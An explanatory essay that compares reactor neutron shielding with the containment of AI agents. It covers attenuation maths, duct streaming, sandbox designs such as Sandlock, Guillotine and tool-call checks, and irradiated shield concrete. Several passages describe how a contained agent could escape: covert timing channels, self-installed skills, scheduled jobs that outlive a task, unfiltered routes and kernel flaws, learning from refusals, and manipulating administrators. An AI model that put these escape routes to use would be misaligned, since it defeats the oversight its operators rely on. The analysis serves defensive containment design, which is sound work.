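# Neutron shielding as an analogy for containing AI systems: what the record of ageing barriers shows

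## Shields, remote handling and sandboxes: what is being compared

Neutron shielding is the branch of nuclear engineering that keeps neutrons away from people and equipment. A working reactor releases enormous numbers of neutrons, usually two or three from each uranium nucleus that splits. Those that escape the core can injure people, damage materials and make ordinary steel radioactive. Engineers surround the reactor with thick barriers, use manipulators for maintenance where nobody can safely stand, and choose materials that become as little radioactive as possible.

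The containment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a much younger practice. When an AI system can take actions, developers run it inside a restricted computing environment, limit its permissions, and control who may change those limits. In both fields, people keep the thing behind the barrier running because it is useful, and they have to maintain the barrier for as long as it runs. Few writers have compared neutron shields with AI containment. Whether the older field's experience with ageing barriers can guide the younger one depends first on what each barrier does.

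### Neutrons and gamma rays

A reactor gives off both gamma rays, which are electromagnetic waves like X-rays, and neutrons, which are particles with mass and no electric charge. They call for different shielding materials. According to *Radiation Basics*, a primer from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, several feet of concrete or a few inches of lead will block gamma rays, while neutrons require very thick material that contains hydrogen, such as water or concrete. For maintenance, it matters more that a neutron can lodge in a nucleus and make it radioactive, a process called activation. Gamma rays generally cannot do this, and of the five kinds of ionising radiation the primer describes, only neutrons do.

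Neutrons lose energy by colliding with nuclei. Japan's Ministry of the Environment explains that they lose the most when they hit a hydrogen nucleus, a single proton with almost the same mass as a neutron. Similarly, a billiard ball can stop dead when it hits another head-on, but bounces off a cannonball at nearly full speed. According to *Chapter 6 Shielding Materials and Neutron Energy Spectra*, from Cossairt's Fermilab course text *Radiation Physics for Personnel and Environmental Protection* (2014), a neutron can pass nearly all its energy to a proton in one head-on collision, but at most 28 per cent to a carbon nucleus. The same formula gives about 2 per cent for lead, so lead is poor at slowing neutrons even though it stops gamma rays well. Much of concrete's value as a neutron shield comes from the water bound up in it, which holds almost all of its hydrogen.

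A shield must also absorb the neutrons it has slowed down. Hydrogen can capture them, but it rarely does, and each capture releases a gamma ray of 2.2 million electronvolts, which is itself a hazard. A boron-10 nucleus is more than eleven thousand times as likely to capture a slow neutron. Physicists express the chance of capture as a target area, measured in barns, which is 0.33 for hydrogen and 3,837 for boron-10. After the capture, the boron nucleus breaks into lithium and a helium nucleus that stops almost at once, usually with a much weaker gamma ray. Manufacturers therefore sell polyethylene, a plastic rich in hydrogen, with boron mixed in.

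Panels of neutron absorber, usually containing boron-10, also line the pools where nuclear power plants store used fuel, to prevent a chain reaction in the fuel. They are easy to confuse with shielding, but protecting people from radiation is not their main purpose.

### What each reactor measure is for

The NRC glossary entry *Biological shield* defines the term as a mass of absorbing material that reduces radiation around a reactor or source to a level safe for humans. The entry *Radiation shielding* also includes protection for work areas and radiation-sensitive devices. *Thermal shield* describes a dense inner layer that reduces radiation heating in the reactor vessel and in the concrete biological shield, which designers therefore also have to protect from the reactor.

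Shielding also determines where people can go and when. *A Review of Maritime Nuclear Reactor Systems* (Holbert, 2025) describes two shields on nuclear-powered ships. The primary shield surrounds the reactor and allows short visits to the containment vessel after shutdown. The secondary shield, further out, reduces the crew's exposure to any radioactive material inside the vessel, for instance after an accident.

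Nuclear engineers distinguish containment, which holds radioactive material in, from shielding, which weakens the radiation that passes through it. Holbert lists the four barriers to release in the international safety code for nuclear merchant ships (the fuel cladding, the pressure boundary of the coolant, the containment structure and an outer safety enclosure) and treats the shields separately. Writers on AI use "containment" for almost any restriction, and this looser usage has shaped their comparisons.

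A shield does not protect workers who have to go inside it to make repairs. Operators therefore use remote handling for such work, either controlling manipulators from behind a thick wall and window or sending in a robot. This protects maintenance workers, often from parts that neutrons have activated and that keep emitting gamma rays after the reactor has stopped.

Activation control reduces how much of that work needs a robot. For the parts that neutrons will strike, the designer picks materials that produce little long-lived radioactivity. Stainless steel, for example, can yield long-lived cobalt-60, which pure iron cannot. Holbert reproduces figures that Admiral Hyman Rickover and colleagues published in 1957 for two coolants in early American submarines. One minute after shutdown, the radiation was 0.2 roentgens an hour (the roentgen is an old unit of exposure) near a water coolant system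 and 500,000 near a sodium system. Only the water system was accessible for maintenance. Neutrons turn some of the oxygen in water into nitrogen-16, half of which decays every seven seconds, whereas the sodium-24 they make in sodium takes fifteen hours to fall by half.

### AI agents, sandboxes and maintenance access

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that generates text. In their example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The software around the model passes it the request with descriptions of the available tools. The model's output names a tool, such as a weather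 service, and the software runs that tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the spreadsheet is finished. The model produces only text, and a barrier can be placed at the point where the surrounding software turns that text into actions.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to limit what a program or agent can reach. A typical one might hold copies of a few files, no passwords, and one permitted route for outgoing traffic (egress). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses narrower terms. "Boxing" means regulating an AI's channels to the world outside the data centre, "airgapping" means cutting its external connections, and "sandboxing" means confining it to a synthetic environment.

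Permission limits follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access that the task needs. An agent that summarises invoices, for example, can be allowed to read one folder but not to send email. A written instruction to behave safely does not limit access. Pirch and colleagues point out that it takes effect only through the model, so later text can override it.

Isolation usually comes in layers. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) judges sandboxing most effective when combined with other defences, such as enforced policies or monitoring while the agent runs, and lists lost efficiency among its drawbacks. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a layer that checks each action at the interface where the agent's output leaves the model. A machine-checked proof shows that no action the policy forbids can pass through that interface. A sandbox underneath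 would limit the damage from bugs and bypasses.

AI containment measures can keep people out or keep an agent in. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of AI companies' safety policies, quotes a definition in which these measures are largely information security, which controls who can access the model. The definition adds measures that keep an agent in, to address the risk that people lose control of it. A biological shield resembles only the measures that keep an agent in.

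Somebody also has to maintain the sandbox by installing updates, reading logs, replacing passwords, and widening or narrowing permissions. This requires privileged access, meaning rights that the agent and ordinary users lack. Access is mediated when the maintainer works through a controlled console or an intermediary program that restricts and records each step and requires a colleague's approval for the riskiest ones.

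### The three pairs

This table pairs material from the literature on reactor shields with material from the literature on AI agents. The pairings are a proposal based on inference.

| Pair | At the reactor | Around the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Biological shield and layered isolation | Protects people and equipment outside from neutrons and gamma rays | Protects outside people, data and computer systems from the agent's actions |
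| Remote handling and mediated maintenance access | Protects maintenance workers from the radiation of the parts that they repair | Protects the sandbox's controls from an agent that might act through a maintainer, and from the maintainer's own mistakes |
| Activation control and limits on what an agent leaves behind | Protects later workers from radioactivity that neutrons have created in the materials | Protects later users, administrators and agent sessions from leftover instructions, data and programs |

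The analogy is closest for isolation and weaker for maintenance. Radiation injures a worker who comes too near, while an agent that misleads an administrator can cause damage through the administrator's use of privileged access, without harming the administrator. A robot arm keeps the worker's body out of danger, but a mediated console has to prevent the agent from exploiting the administrator's authority, which is harder.

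An agent can leave quite ordinary things behind. Pirch and colleagues describe agents with long-term memory, files on the user's disk, scheduled jobs, and "skills", which are packages of instructions that sometimes include third-party programs. A scheduled job can restart the agent long after the original task has ended. Unlike the sodium-24 in activated sodium, which decays by half every fifteen hours, the job stays on the machine until somebody deletes it.

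### Four ways a barrier can weaken

A barrier that was adequate on its first day can become inadequate in four ways, and the remedies differ.

A neutron shield can lose material. Fermilab warns that in extremely dry conditions, the water content of concrete can fall to as little as half its initial value over 20 years, which also removes hydrogen. The wall stays just as thick and still stops most gamma rays, but it slows neutrons less well. Water shields can leak, and boron neutron absorbers lose one boron-10 nucleus with each capture. Software has no real equivalent, because network rules don't lose material as they age. The closest case is when someone decides at a particular time to remove a protection, such as when a team switches off a monitor to save money.

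People can add openings to both shields and sandboxes. Every practical shield has penetrations for pipes, cables or doors, and radiation can stream along a gap, largely bypassing the shield material, so builders overlap concrete blocks. Fermilab's *Chapter 8 Accelerator Shielding and Radioactivation*, from the laboratory's safety rules, requires a shielding assessment for any modification that could permanently change how well the shield protects personnel. In a sandbox, a new opening may be a newly permitted website or an added tool, and it takes minutes to create. Nothing inside a reactor can arrange for a new opening in the shield, but some agents can add their own. Those that Pirch and colleagues studied can modify their own code or install skills from online marketplaces, which offer more than a million of them.

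A source can grow stronger while the barrier around it stays unchanged. A wall that lets through one neutron in a million lets through twice as many neutrons when the source doubles in strength. ISOE, an international network on radiation exposure of nuclear workers, includes both the durability of shielding materials and the change of dose rate with time in its criteria for choosing shielding. For an AI sandbox, the equivalent of a stronger source is a more capable model placed in the same environment. The risk of escape does not rise in simple proportion to capability, because a new model may be no harder to contain than the old one, or it may find a flaw that the old one never could.

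Finally, what operators believe about the barrier can stop matching its condition. A drawing may omit a duct, or a configuration page may show a restriction that the software no longer enforces. The mismatch lets a dried-out wall or a forgotten opening go uncorrected, although it removes no protection by itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Radiation Protection Aspects of Design for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) covers checks on whether the protective design remains adequate at different stages of an operating plant's life. Such checks are needed at least as much for agents. Pirch and colleagues found that running the agents in their tests securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration, so a user can easily assume a protection is in place when it is not.

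### Earlier comparisons with nuclear plants

Writers on AI safety have drawn on nuclear power mostly as an example of defence in depth, which means using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses nuclear safety as such an example and asks whether AI safety techniques might fail together. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions control rods and emergency cooling in arguing for stricter containment as AI advances. Two other works go further and take designs from the nuclear field.

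The earlier paper, *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021), models AI confinement on a nuclear plant's safety systems, using a description of the plant that it calls oversimplified. Alexey Turchin had already drawn on an unpublished draft for a post, *The map of “Levels of defence” in AI safety*. The first of the model's four levels, inherently safe design, corresponds to the physical features that keep a reactor from exploding like a bomb. The second, monitoring for a "treacherous turn", the moment when an AI begins to work against its owners, corresponds to the detectors that trigger emergency rods. The third, isolation, corresponds to the concrete containment building, and the fourth, remote measures against an escaped AI, corresponds to the exclusion zone and the iodine tablets. Turchin reasons that if four independent layers each fail one time in ten, all four fail together one time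 in ten thousand. He gives the isolation level about a 10 per cent chance of stopping a malevolent AI.

The concrete in this model holds radioactive material in, and the model does not include neutron shielding or the ageing of a shield. Turchin writes that confinement cannot last indefinitely because the probability of failure "grows in time", but the reasoning concerns repeated use. An AI with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error per question has about a 90 per cent chance of answering 1,000 questions without one. The calculation treats the box as equally strong for every question, so the total risk rises only because more questions are asked. Turchin comes closer to describing a weakening barrier when remarking that an expensive containment system could become obsolete at once when new forms of AI appear, which is comparable to a shield facing a stronger source. The paper also suggests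 resetting an AI's memory between tasks so that it cannot carry out long-term plans, an early version of limiting what an agent leaves behind.

The other work, *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), is a computer architecture. It redesigns the hypervisor, the software that lets separate programs share one machine without interfering with each other, for an AI that may be trying to escape. The security writer Bruce Schneier gave the motive in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025), writing that many proposed AI safety policies lack robust technical enforcement. The AI model runs on its own processor cores, with no physical connection to the memory of the cores that supervise it. Every request to a network or storage device goes through a supervised channel. The supervising cores can halt the model, inspect it, and wipe leftover state in which it might have hidden information.

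Mickens and colleagues propose physical fail-safes outside the software, of a kind they associate with nuclear reactors and rockets. The six levels of isolation range from normal supervised operation, through reversible disconnection of the cables, to destruction of the hardware by fire, flooding or other means. Five of the seven administrators must agree to loosen the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it, partly in case the AI has manipulated some of them. If the control console and a supervising core lose contact, the system goes offline. The paper describes a design and gives no measurements from a working system.

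Like Turchin, Mickens and colleagues borrow layered defence from nuclear practice and add the physical fail-safes, but they never discuss ageing shields. They do propose inspections that address some of the same problems. People would periodically check the hardware for tampering and for components that an AI had persuaded a technician to add, which is in effect a search for new openings. Regulators would visit in person to confirm that the tamper-resistant enclosures were intact and that operators were maintaining the destruction mechanisms. The paper sets no interval for these inspections and doesn't discuss how quickly an isolation layer might weaken between them.

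## What calculation says about layers and gaps

Nuclear engineers can estimate in advance how much a given loss of shielding will raise the dose behind it, because a short formula links dose to shield thickness. In theory, layers of software isolation multiply protection in a similar way. In both fields, the multiplication fails once something can get round the layers. The worked examples use round numbers for illustration and don't describe any actual reactor or sandbox.

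### The attenuation law

Think of a shield as a stack of thin slices, each of which stops the same fraction of the neutrons that reach it. The dose behind the shield then falls by a constant proportion with every centimetre:

D = D₀ × exp(−Σx)

D₀ is the dose at a given spot without the shield, D is the dose at that spot with it, and x is the thickness of the shield in centimetres. Σ, the macroscopic cross section, is the probability per centimetre of travel that a neutron will interact with a nucleus. The term exp(−Σx) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −Σx. As Shultis and Faw show in *Radiation Shielding and Radiological Protection*, a neutron travels an average distance of 1/Σ before its first interaction. If Σ is 0.1 per centimetre, that distance is 10 centimetres.

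Designers often measure shielding in tenth-value layers. A tenth-value layer is the thickness that cuts the dose to a tenth, which is ln 10/Σ, or about 2.3/Σ. With the same Σ of 0.1, it is 23 centimetres. Each further layer cuts the remaining dose to a tenth.

Six tenth-value layers let through one millionth (10⁻⁶) of the dose. Suppose the shield loses 10 per cent of its effective thickness (the product Σx), either because the wall has become thinner or because it has dried out and each centimetre stops fewer neutrons. The shield is now equivalent to 5.4 layers, and transmission rises to about four millionths (10⁻⁵·⁴). The dose is four times what it was, but still some 250,000 times lower than with no shield.

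The multiplier depends on how much shielding there was to begin with. Losing 10 per cent of a shield of two tenth-value layers raises the dose by a factor of 1.6, while losing 10 per cent of twelve layers raises it by a factor of 16. An inspector who reports only the percentage lost has therefore not given enough information to calculate the increase in dose.

### What the formula omits

The simple law treats every interaction as if it removed the particle, but many particles only change direction and carry on. For gamma rays, engineers correct for this by multiplying the result by a build-up factor, B. The NRC's *A Review of the Effects of Radiation on Microstructure and Properties* (2013) gives the formula without B for a narrow beam and with B for a broad one. *How reliable is TVT (10th Value Thickness) in radiation shielding calculations?*, a page from the radiation-protection consultancy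 Ionactive, gives the thickness of lead needed for a tenfold reduction in gamma rays from caesium-137. The simple law gives 18.1 millimetres, but in practice it takes 22, about a fifth more.

Build-up is harder to correct for with neutrons. Shultis and Faw write that it depends on the isotopes in the shield, the energies of the neutrons and, above all, the geometry, so tables of build-up factors, which work well for gamma rays, can be badly wrong for neutrons. Neutron collisions also produce gamma rays inside the shield, which must be calculated separately. According to the NRC review, engineers cannot calculate neutron shielding as accurately as gamma-ray shielding.

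Σ depends on the neutron's energy. Hydrogen is more likely to scatter a slow neutron than a fast one, so the fastest neutrons penetrate furthest, and a neutron that has collided once with hydrogen usually collides again close by. Engineers can therefore often replace Σ with a removal cross section, which counts only the collisions that take a neutron out of the fast range. This works only if there is enough hydrogen in or behind the heavier material to remove neutrons that have lost only a little energy. *External Radiation Protection*, a chapter of University of Illinois course notes, likewise restricts the exponential formula for fast neutrons to "special circumstances". Ordinary concrete contains barely enough water for the removal method, and Shultis and Faw urge caution with very dry concrete. Drying therefore lets more neutrons through and makes the simplest method of predicting how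 many less reliable.

Radiation spreads out as it travels, so the dose from a small source falls with the square of the distance even in empty space. Shields are also uneven. If half of a wall's area is five tenth-value layers thick and the other half seven, the average thickness is six, but the average transmission is about 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is five times the transmission of a uniform six-layer wall, because thinning one half adds far more radiation than thickening the other removes. Shultis and Faw call this effect channelling and warn that anyone who neglects it will overestimate how well the shield works.

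For serious design work, engineers simulate the paths of many individual particles. These simulations are less precise beyond a shield than inside it. *Neutron shielding and activation of the MASTU device and surrounds* (2014) reports on a British fusion experiment, which needs shielding because fusion reactors also release neutrons. The statistical error was below 1 per cent inside the concrete blockhouse around the machine, but 15 to 20 per cent beyond the shielding walls. Few simulated neutrons get that far, so the estimate is least certain on the side where people stand.

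### A duct through the wall

An opening increases transmission more than any of these corrections. Suppose a duct covers 10⁻⁴ of the area of the six-layer wall and passes a tenth of the neutrons that enter it. Averaged over the wall, the duct transmits 10⁻⁵ of the incoming neutrons, ten times as many as the solid shield, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the owner doubles the wall's thickness, transmission through the solid part falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², but the duct still transmits 10⁻⁵, so the total drops by only 9 per cent.

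This slightly understates the benefit of the thicker wall, because the duct gets longer too. Shultis and Faw show that the dose at the end of a long, straight duct falls roughly with the square of its length, so doubling the length would cut a narrow duct's contribution to about a quarter. The total would then be 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, about a quarter of what it was before, with twice the concrete.

One tenth is also a high estimate for a narrow duct. For a duct a metre long and 15 centimetres across, with neutrons arriving equally from all directions, the formula for the direct line of sight gives a dose at the far end of about 0.3 per cent of the dose at the entrance, not counting reflection from the walls. With that figure, the duct in the example would add less to the average dose than the solid wall does. The average over the whole wall would therefore hide the hot spot at the duct's mouth, where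 a person would receive nearly 3,000 times the dose that comes through the concrete beside it.

Experience supports the calculation. The early X-10 reactor, at what is now Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had more neutron shielding than it needed, but its operators still found neutrons and gamma rays streaming around the access holes. Streaming also caused the 1974 radiation leak on the Japanese nuclear ship *Mutsu*.

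### Bends, steps and plugs

Designers reduce streaming mainly by removing the straight path. In a duct with one bend, a neutron has to reach the bend, scatter off the patch of wall visible from the exit, and then travel down the second leg. The dose falls with the square of the length of each leg, and the wall absorbs some of the neutrons in between. If a duct is straight and its length is 20 times its radius, the direct dose falls in proportion to (1/20)², or 1 in 400. With a right-angle bend halfway, the two legs give (1/10)² × (1/10)², or 1 in 10,000, so the bend reduces the dose by at least another factor of 25.

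That figure leaves out neutrons that reach the bend or the exit by bouncing along the walls. Bends stop gamma rays very effectively because the rays lose so much at each reflection. The Armour Research Foundation's *Radiation Streaming in Ducts and Shelter Entranceways* describes measurements of gamma rays in concrete ducts with two right-angle bends, in both Z and U shapes. The second bend greatly increased the attenuation, especially in the smallest ducts, which were one foot square. Fast neutrons, however, slow down in the duct walls, and slow neutrons can then bounce many times. If the walls return half of the dose at each bounce, all the later bounces together contribute as much as the first. Shultis and Faw consider bends far less effective for neutrons than for gamma rays, and note that neutrons can get round several of them.

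*Conceptual Design Report A Compact Photon Source* (2017) gives a more reassuring estimate for a device at a particle accelerator. The estimate is for a channel 15 centimetres across and a metre long, at right angles to the beam. A neutron would need about 45 reflections to diffuse through it, and each reflection returns only 30 to 50 per cent of the neutrons. Even at 50 per cent, only about three neutrons in every hundred trillion would get through. However, this counts only the neutrons that diffuse through. Others can fly straight through or bounce once towards the exit, which is presumably why the designers still recommend a chicane, or zigzag, and want the channel to start away from the hottest part of the absorber.

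The same idea applies to the joints between blocks, which can be stepped. Halley and Miller (1986) calculated neutron streaming between the wedge-shaped shield sectors of STARFIRE, a conceptual fusion power plant, and concluded that the gaps would need a step or an offset. At the British experiment, the gas pipes enter the blockhouse through a labyrinth for the same reason.

The remaining method is to fill the hole. *Nuclear analysis and shielding optimisation in support of the ITER In-Vessel Viewing* (2014) reports simulations of an inspection system that looks through an opening into ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. With the opening unshielded, streaming neutrons dominated the results, and the dose rate for workers a day after shutdown was far above the project's limit of 10 microsieverts an hour. Shielding blocks near the probe brought the rate down to just over the limit,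 and more blocks, level with the biological shield, brought it below. In a real machine, workers who remove a plug must also put it back, so part of the protection depends on procedure.

### Confinement and complete mediation

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, examined the related problem of how to stop a running program from passing information to anyone except its caller. Suppose a customer gives confidential figures to a calculation service that somebody else wrote. The service could save the figures in a file for its owner to read later. It could also slow the computer down in a pattern that another program times and decodes. This second channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but with a suitable code it will carry the information reliably as long as the service has some effect on the machine, however small.

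A program is guaranteed to be confined if it keeps nothing from one call to the next and calls no other program. *The Confinement Problem*, Campbell's university slides on the paper, calls this total isolation impractical and gives a looser rule, under which a confined program may call other programs only if they are also confined or somebody has decided to trust them. An AI agent is useful because it can call on tools, websites and files, so its developers have to choose the looser rule, and everything they trust becomes a penetration.

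*A Note on the Confinement Problem* points out that a customer whose data leaks will generally see no sign of it. Leaks through a neutron shield are easier to detect. A technician with a neutron detector can walk along the outside of a wall and find a duct that is missing from the drawings, whereas stolen data on its way to a permitted website can look much like ordinary traffic.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles, including least privilege, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every protected object, and fail-safe defaults require it to refuse any access that no rule explicitly permits. They also advised designers to minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on, since a flaw there can affect everybody.

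Complete mediation is the software counterpart of a wall without ducts. Pirch and colleagues apply it to agents, arguing that a sandbox gives full protection only if all the relevant effects pass through it. IronClaw, one of the four agents they studied, runs tools inside a restricted environment when the agent calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through an MCP server, a common type of connector to outside tools. Network limits can have the same defect. If a filter covers web browsing but not email or shell commands, an attacker can use one of those instead. Making the browsing filter stricter would then add little protection, like the extra concrete in the duct example.

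### Fixed rules and run-time decisions

A sandbox that mediates an agent's actions can apply some rules before it knows what the agent will do, and others only when the agent acts. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a tool for running agents' code on a developer's own Linux computer, separates the two. It assigns the rules set in advance to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files or network connections. These rules list the folders a program may read or change, the network ports it may use and the kinds of request that are always forbidden.

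Other decisions depend on details that nobody knows in advance, such as the exact command the model will generate. For these, the kernel pauses the program and passes the request to a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox. For example, when an agent installs a software package and then tests it, the installation needs the internet but the test usually does not. The supervisor can detect when the test starts and withdraw network access.

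Unlike a fixed rule, a run-time check can be tricked. For example, a program can ask to connect to a permitted address, then swap in a different one after the check but before the connection. *Sandlock*'s supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide a case reliably, *Sandlock* refuses the request, in line with fail-safe defaults.

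Some gaps remain because a rule that permits an address does not control what a program sends there, and an attacker may have an account with the same service. *Sandlock* can filter individual web requests, but for encrypted traffic this works only if the program inside accepts a special certificate. Otherwise, the supervisor checks only the destination. Wang and Zheng also let developers split a task into stages, so that the stage that reads private data has no network access and the stage with network access receives only what comes through a defined pipe. Like a bend in a duct, this removes the straight path from the private files to the internet, but data can still get out through the pipe.

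*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a system that makes the run-time decision at the level of tool calls, above the kernel. Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, makes the system. It intercepts each tool call before the tool runs and checks it against a written policy, such as a maximum payment or a list of approved recipients. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds. Ordinary sandboxes do not enforce such rules, because a fraudulent payment through a permitted service looks the same at the kernel level as a legitimate one. But the passport system relies on the surrounding software to submit every call, and it does not defend against attacks on the kernel. It also cannot monitor what a program does after an approved command has started it.

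| System | Fixed in advance | Decided at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Docker container | Visible files, separate network, default filter on requests to the kernel | No programmable policy |
| Firecracker microVM (a small virtual machine) | Virtual disk and network connection | No programmable policy |
| gVisor | Visible files and network, behind a substitute kernel | No programmable policy |
| *Sandlock* | Folders, ports, forbidden requests to the kernel | Destinations, web requests, new limits as the task changes |
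| Open Agent Passport | The agent's permitted actions and limits | Whether each tool call complies |

The first four rows follow the comparison by Wang and Zheng, who have an interest in showing what their own tool adds. Developers might accept a thinner barrier because it starts faster. In the same comparison, *Sandlock* starts in about 6 milliseconds, against about 100 for Firecracker and 300 for Docker, and an agent may start dozens of short programs a minute. Uchibeke regards sandboxes and checks on tool calls as complementary, which seems right, since each covers paths that the other misses.

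### When layers fail together

Suppose an agent sits behind three layers, each failing 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶. Six tenth-value layers give the same figure by the same kind of multiplication.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a single cause that defeats all three layers at once. This common cause occurs with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The other failures coincide less than once in a million, so the combined probability is about 10⁻³, a thousand times higher than the first estimate. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change it. To reduce the probability of the common cause to 10⁻⁶, the designer would have to ensure that it accounted for no more than one in 10,000 of each layer's failures.

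Turchin's estimate that four layers would all fail one time in 10,000 is just as sensitive. If a tenth of each layer's failures came from a cause shared by all four, the figure would be about one in 100.

Such causes are easy to find in software. *Sandlock* has several layers, but all of them rely on one Linux kernel, and Wang and Zheng exclude flaws in that kernel from their threat model. A single serious flaw could disable the file rules, the network rules and the supervisor's control together. Running the whole arrangement inside a virtual machine would add a second kernel, but it would also slow the start, and two copies of Linux can contain the same flaw. The agents that Pirch and colleagues tested have a more basic problem. In all four, the code that controls access to files has the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text-handling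 code has a good chance of controlling file access too.

Shields can have common-cause failures too. If builders pour a whole wall from one poor batch of concrete, every layer will be weak. The duct and the kernel flaw instead bypass the layers altogether, and in both cases the useful work is finding the bypass.

### Many attempts

An agent may act many thousands of times, so even a small chance of escape per attempt adds up. If each attempt to get out succeeds with a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100,000 attempts is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. At 10⁻³ per attempt, the figure from the common-cause example, at least one success becomes more likely than not after about 700 attempts.

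If 10⁻³ is the chance that the kernel contains a fatal flaw, rather than the chance that a given attempt succeeds, then repeated attempts do not raise it, because the flaw is either there or not. But if it is there, an attacker who has found it can use it every time.

Testing can hardly confirm figures as low as one in a million. Uchibeke reports a public contest with a $5,000 prize in which people tried to talk an agent into forbidden actions. Under a permissive policy, they persuaded the model 74.6 per cent of the time. Under a strict policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded. This is good evidence that the strict policy helps a great deal, but even if the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in 300 at the 95 per cent confidence level. To support a claim of one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without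 a success.

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that the layers act independently. This is nearly true for neutrons. The formula uses one probability for every centimetre because crossing earlier layers does not make a neutron more likely to cross the next one. The main exception is that the surviving neutrons are disproportionately fast and so harder to stop. The assumption holds less well for AI systems, because an attacker, whether a person or an AI agent, can read an error message, work out which layer refused the request and try something else.

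If the chance of success stays at 10⁻⁶ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100,000 attempts is 9.5 per cent. If this kind of learning doubles the chance per attempt after every 20,000 attempts, the overall chance rises to about 46 per cent. If it doubles after every 10,000, at least one success is almost certain.

Layers protect even less if the attacker can defeat them one at a time. Three layers that each yield to one attempt in a hundred should take about a million attempts to beat all at once. If the attacker can tell when each layer has given way, and can keep that progress while working on the next, the expected number is about 300. This is a practical reason for Lampson's rule that a confined program should keep nothing between calls, and for Turchin's suggestion of resetting an AI's memory between tasks. A reset makes the agent start again from the first layer, but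 it doesn't affect a human attacker outside the sandbox, who can remember every refusal.

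## Laboratory tests of irradiated shield concrete

The neutrons that a biological shield stops gradually change its concrete, especially in the few centimetres nearest the reactor, and the attenuation formula does not account for this. Researchers have studied the change mainly by exposing small samples in research reactors for days to a few years, but plant operators need to know what will happen to a wall two metres thick over 60 or 80 years.

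### How neutrons crack concrete

Stones and sand, together called aggregate, make up about 70 per cent of a shield's concrete by volume, and a paste of cement and water binds them. When a fast neutron hits an atom in a mineral crystal, it can knock the atom out of place, and that atom can then displace others. Le Pape explains in *Literature Review of Potential Synergistic Degradation Modes in Reinforced Nuclear Concrete* (2025) that the damage gradually turns an orderly crystal into a disordered solid, which usually takes up more room.

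How much aggregate swells under neutron irradiation depends on its minerals. *Assessment of Neutron-Induced Crack Volume on Aggregates of Varied Mineralogy* (Sabatino, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) gives the maximum swelling as nearly 18 per cent by volume for quartz, 8 per cent for feldspars, and less than 0.3 per cent for the carbonates in limestone. Builders usually took stone from the nearest quarry, so two shields of the same design can age very differently.

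Most rocks are mixtures of minerals that swell by different amounts under neutron irradiation. A quartz crystal also swells more in some directions than in others, so cracks open between the grains and through them. The swelling stones strain the surrounding cement paste, which is shrinking as it dries, until the paste cracks too.

Gamma rays act mainly on the paste. The electrons they knock loose have too little energy to displace atoms in the solid. The rays mainly split water molecules in the pores of the paste. They also warm the concrete, and both effects dry it. In one experiment that Le Pape reviews, pure Portland cement paste began to deteriorate at a dose of 130 million grays (a gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram). Le Pape, Cheniour and colleagues (*Effects of Neutron Irradiation on the Structural Performance*, 2024) expect the inner surface of a shield to receive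 100 to 400 million grays in 80 years, so gamma damage to the paste is possible. But Le Pape finds no recent evidence of a gamma dose above which concrete as a whole degrades, and the Oak Ridge researchers regard swelling aggregate as the main cause of lost strength.

### Which neutrons count

Researchers measure exposure as fluence, the number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre. Slow neutrons displace few atoms, so the count has to start at a minimum energy. *Radiation-Induced Degradation of Concrete in NPPs* (Remec, Rosseel and colleagues, 2018) reports that neutrons above 0.1 million electronvolts (MeV) cause about 95 per cent of the atomic displacements in several common aggregate minerals. Neutrons above 1 MeV, the cutoff in many older experiments, cause only 20 to 25 per cent. The paper therefore recommends counting from 0.1 MeV.

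*Characterization of Radiation Fields in Biological Shields of Nuclear Power Plants* (Remec, Rosseel and colleagues, 2016) shows how much the choice matters. It calculated the highest fluence in the shields of two American pressurised water reactors, one with two coolant loops and one with three. Measurements in the gap between the reactor vessel and the shield typically agreed with the calculations to within 10 per cent.

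| Years of operation | Two-loop, above 0.1 MeV | Three-loop, above 0.1 MeV | Two-loop, above 1 MeV | Three-loop, above 1 MeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 60 | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 80 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |

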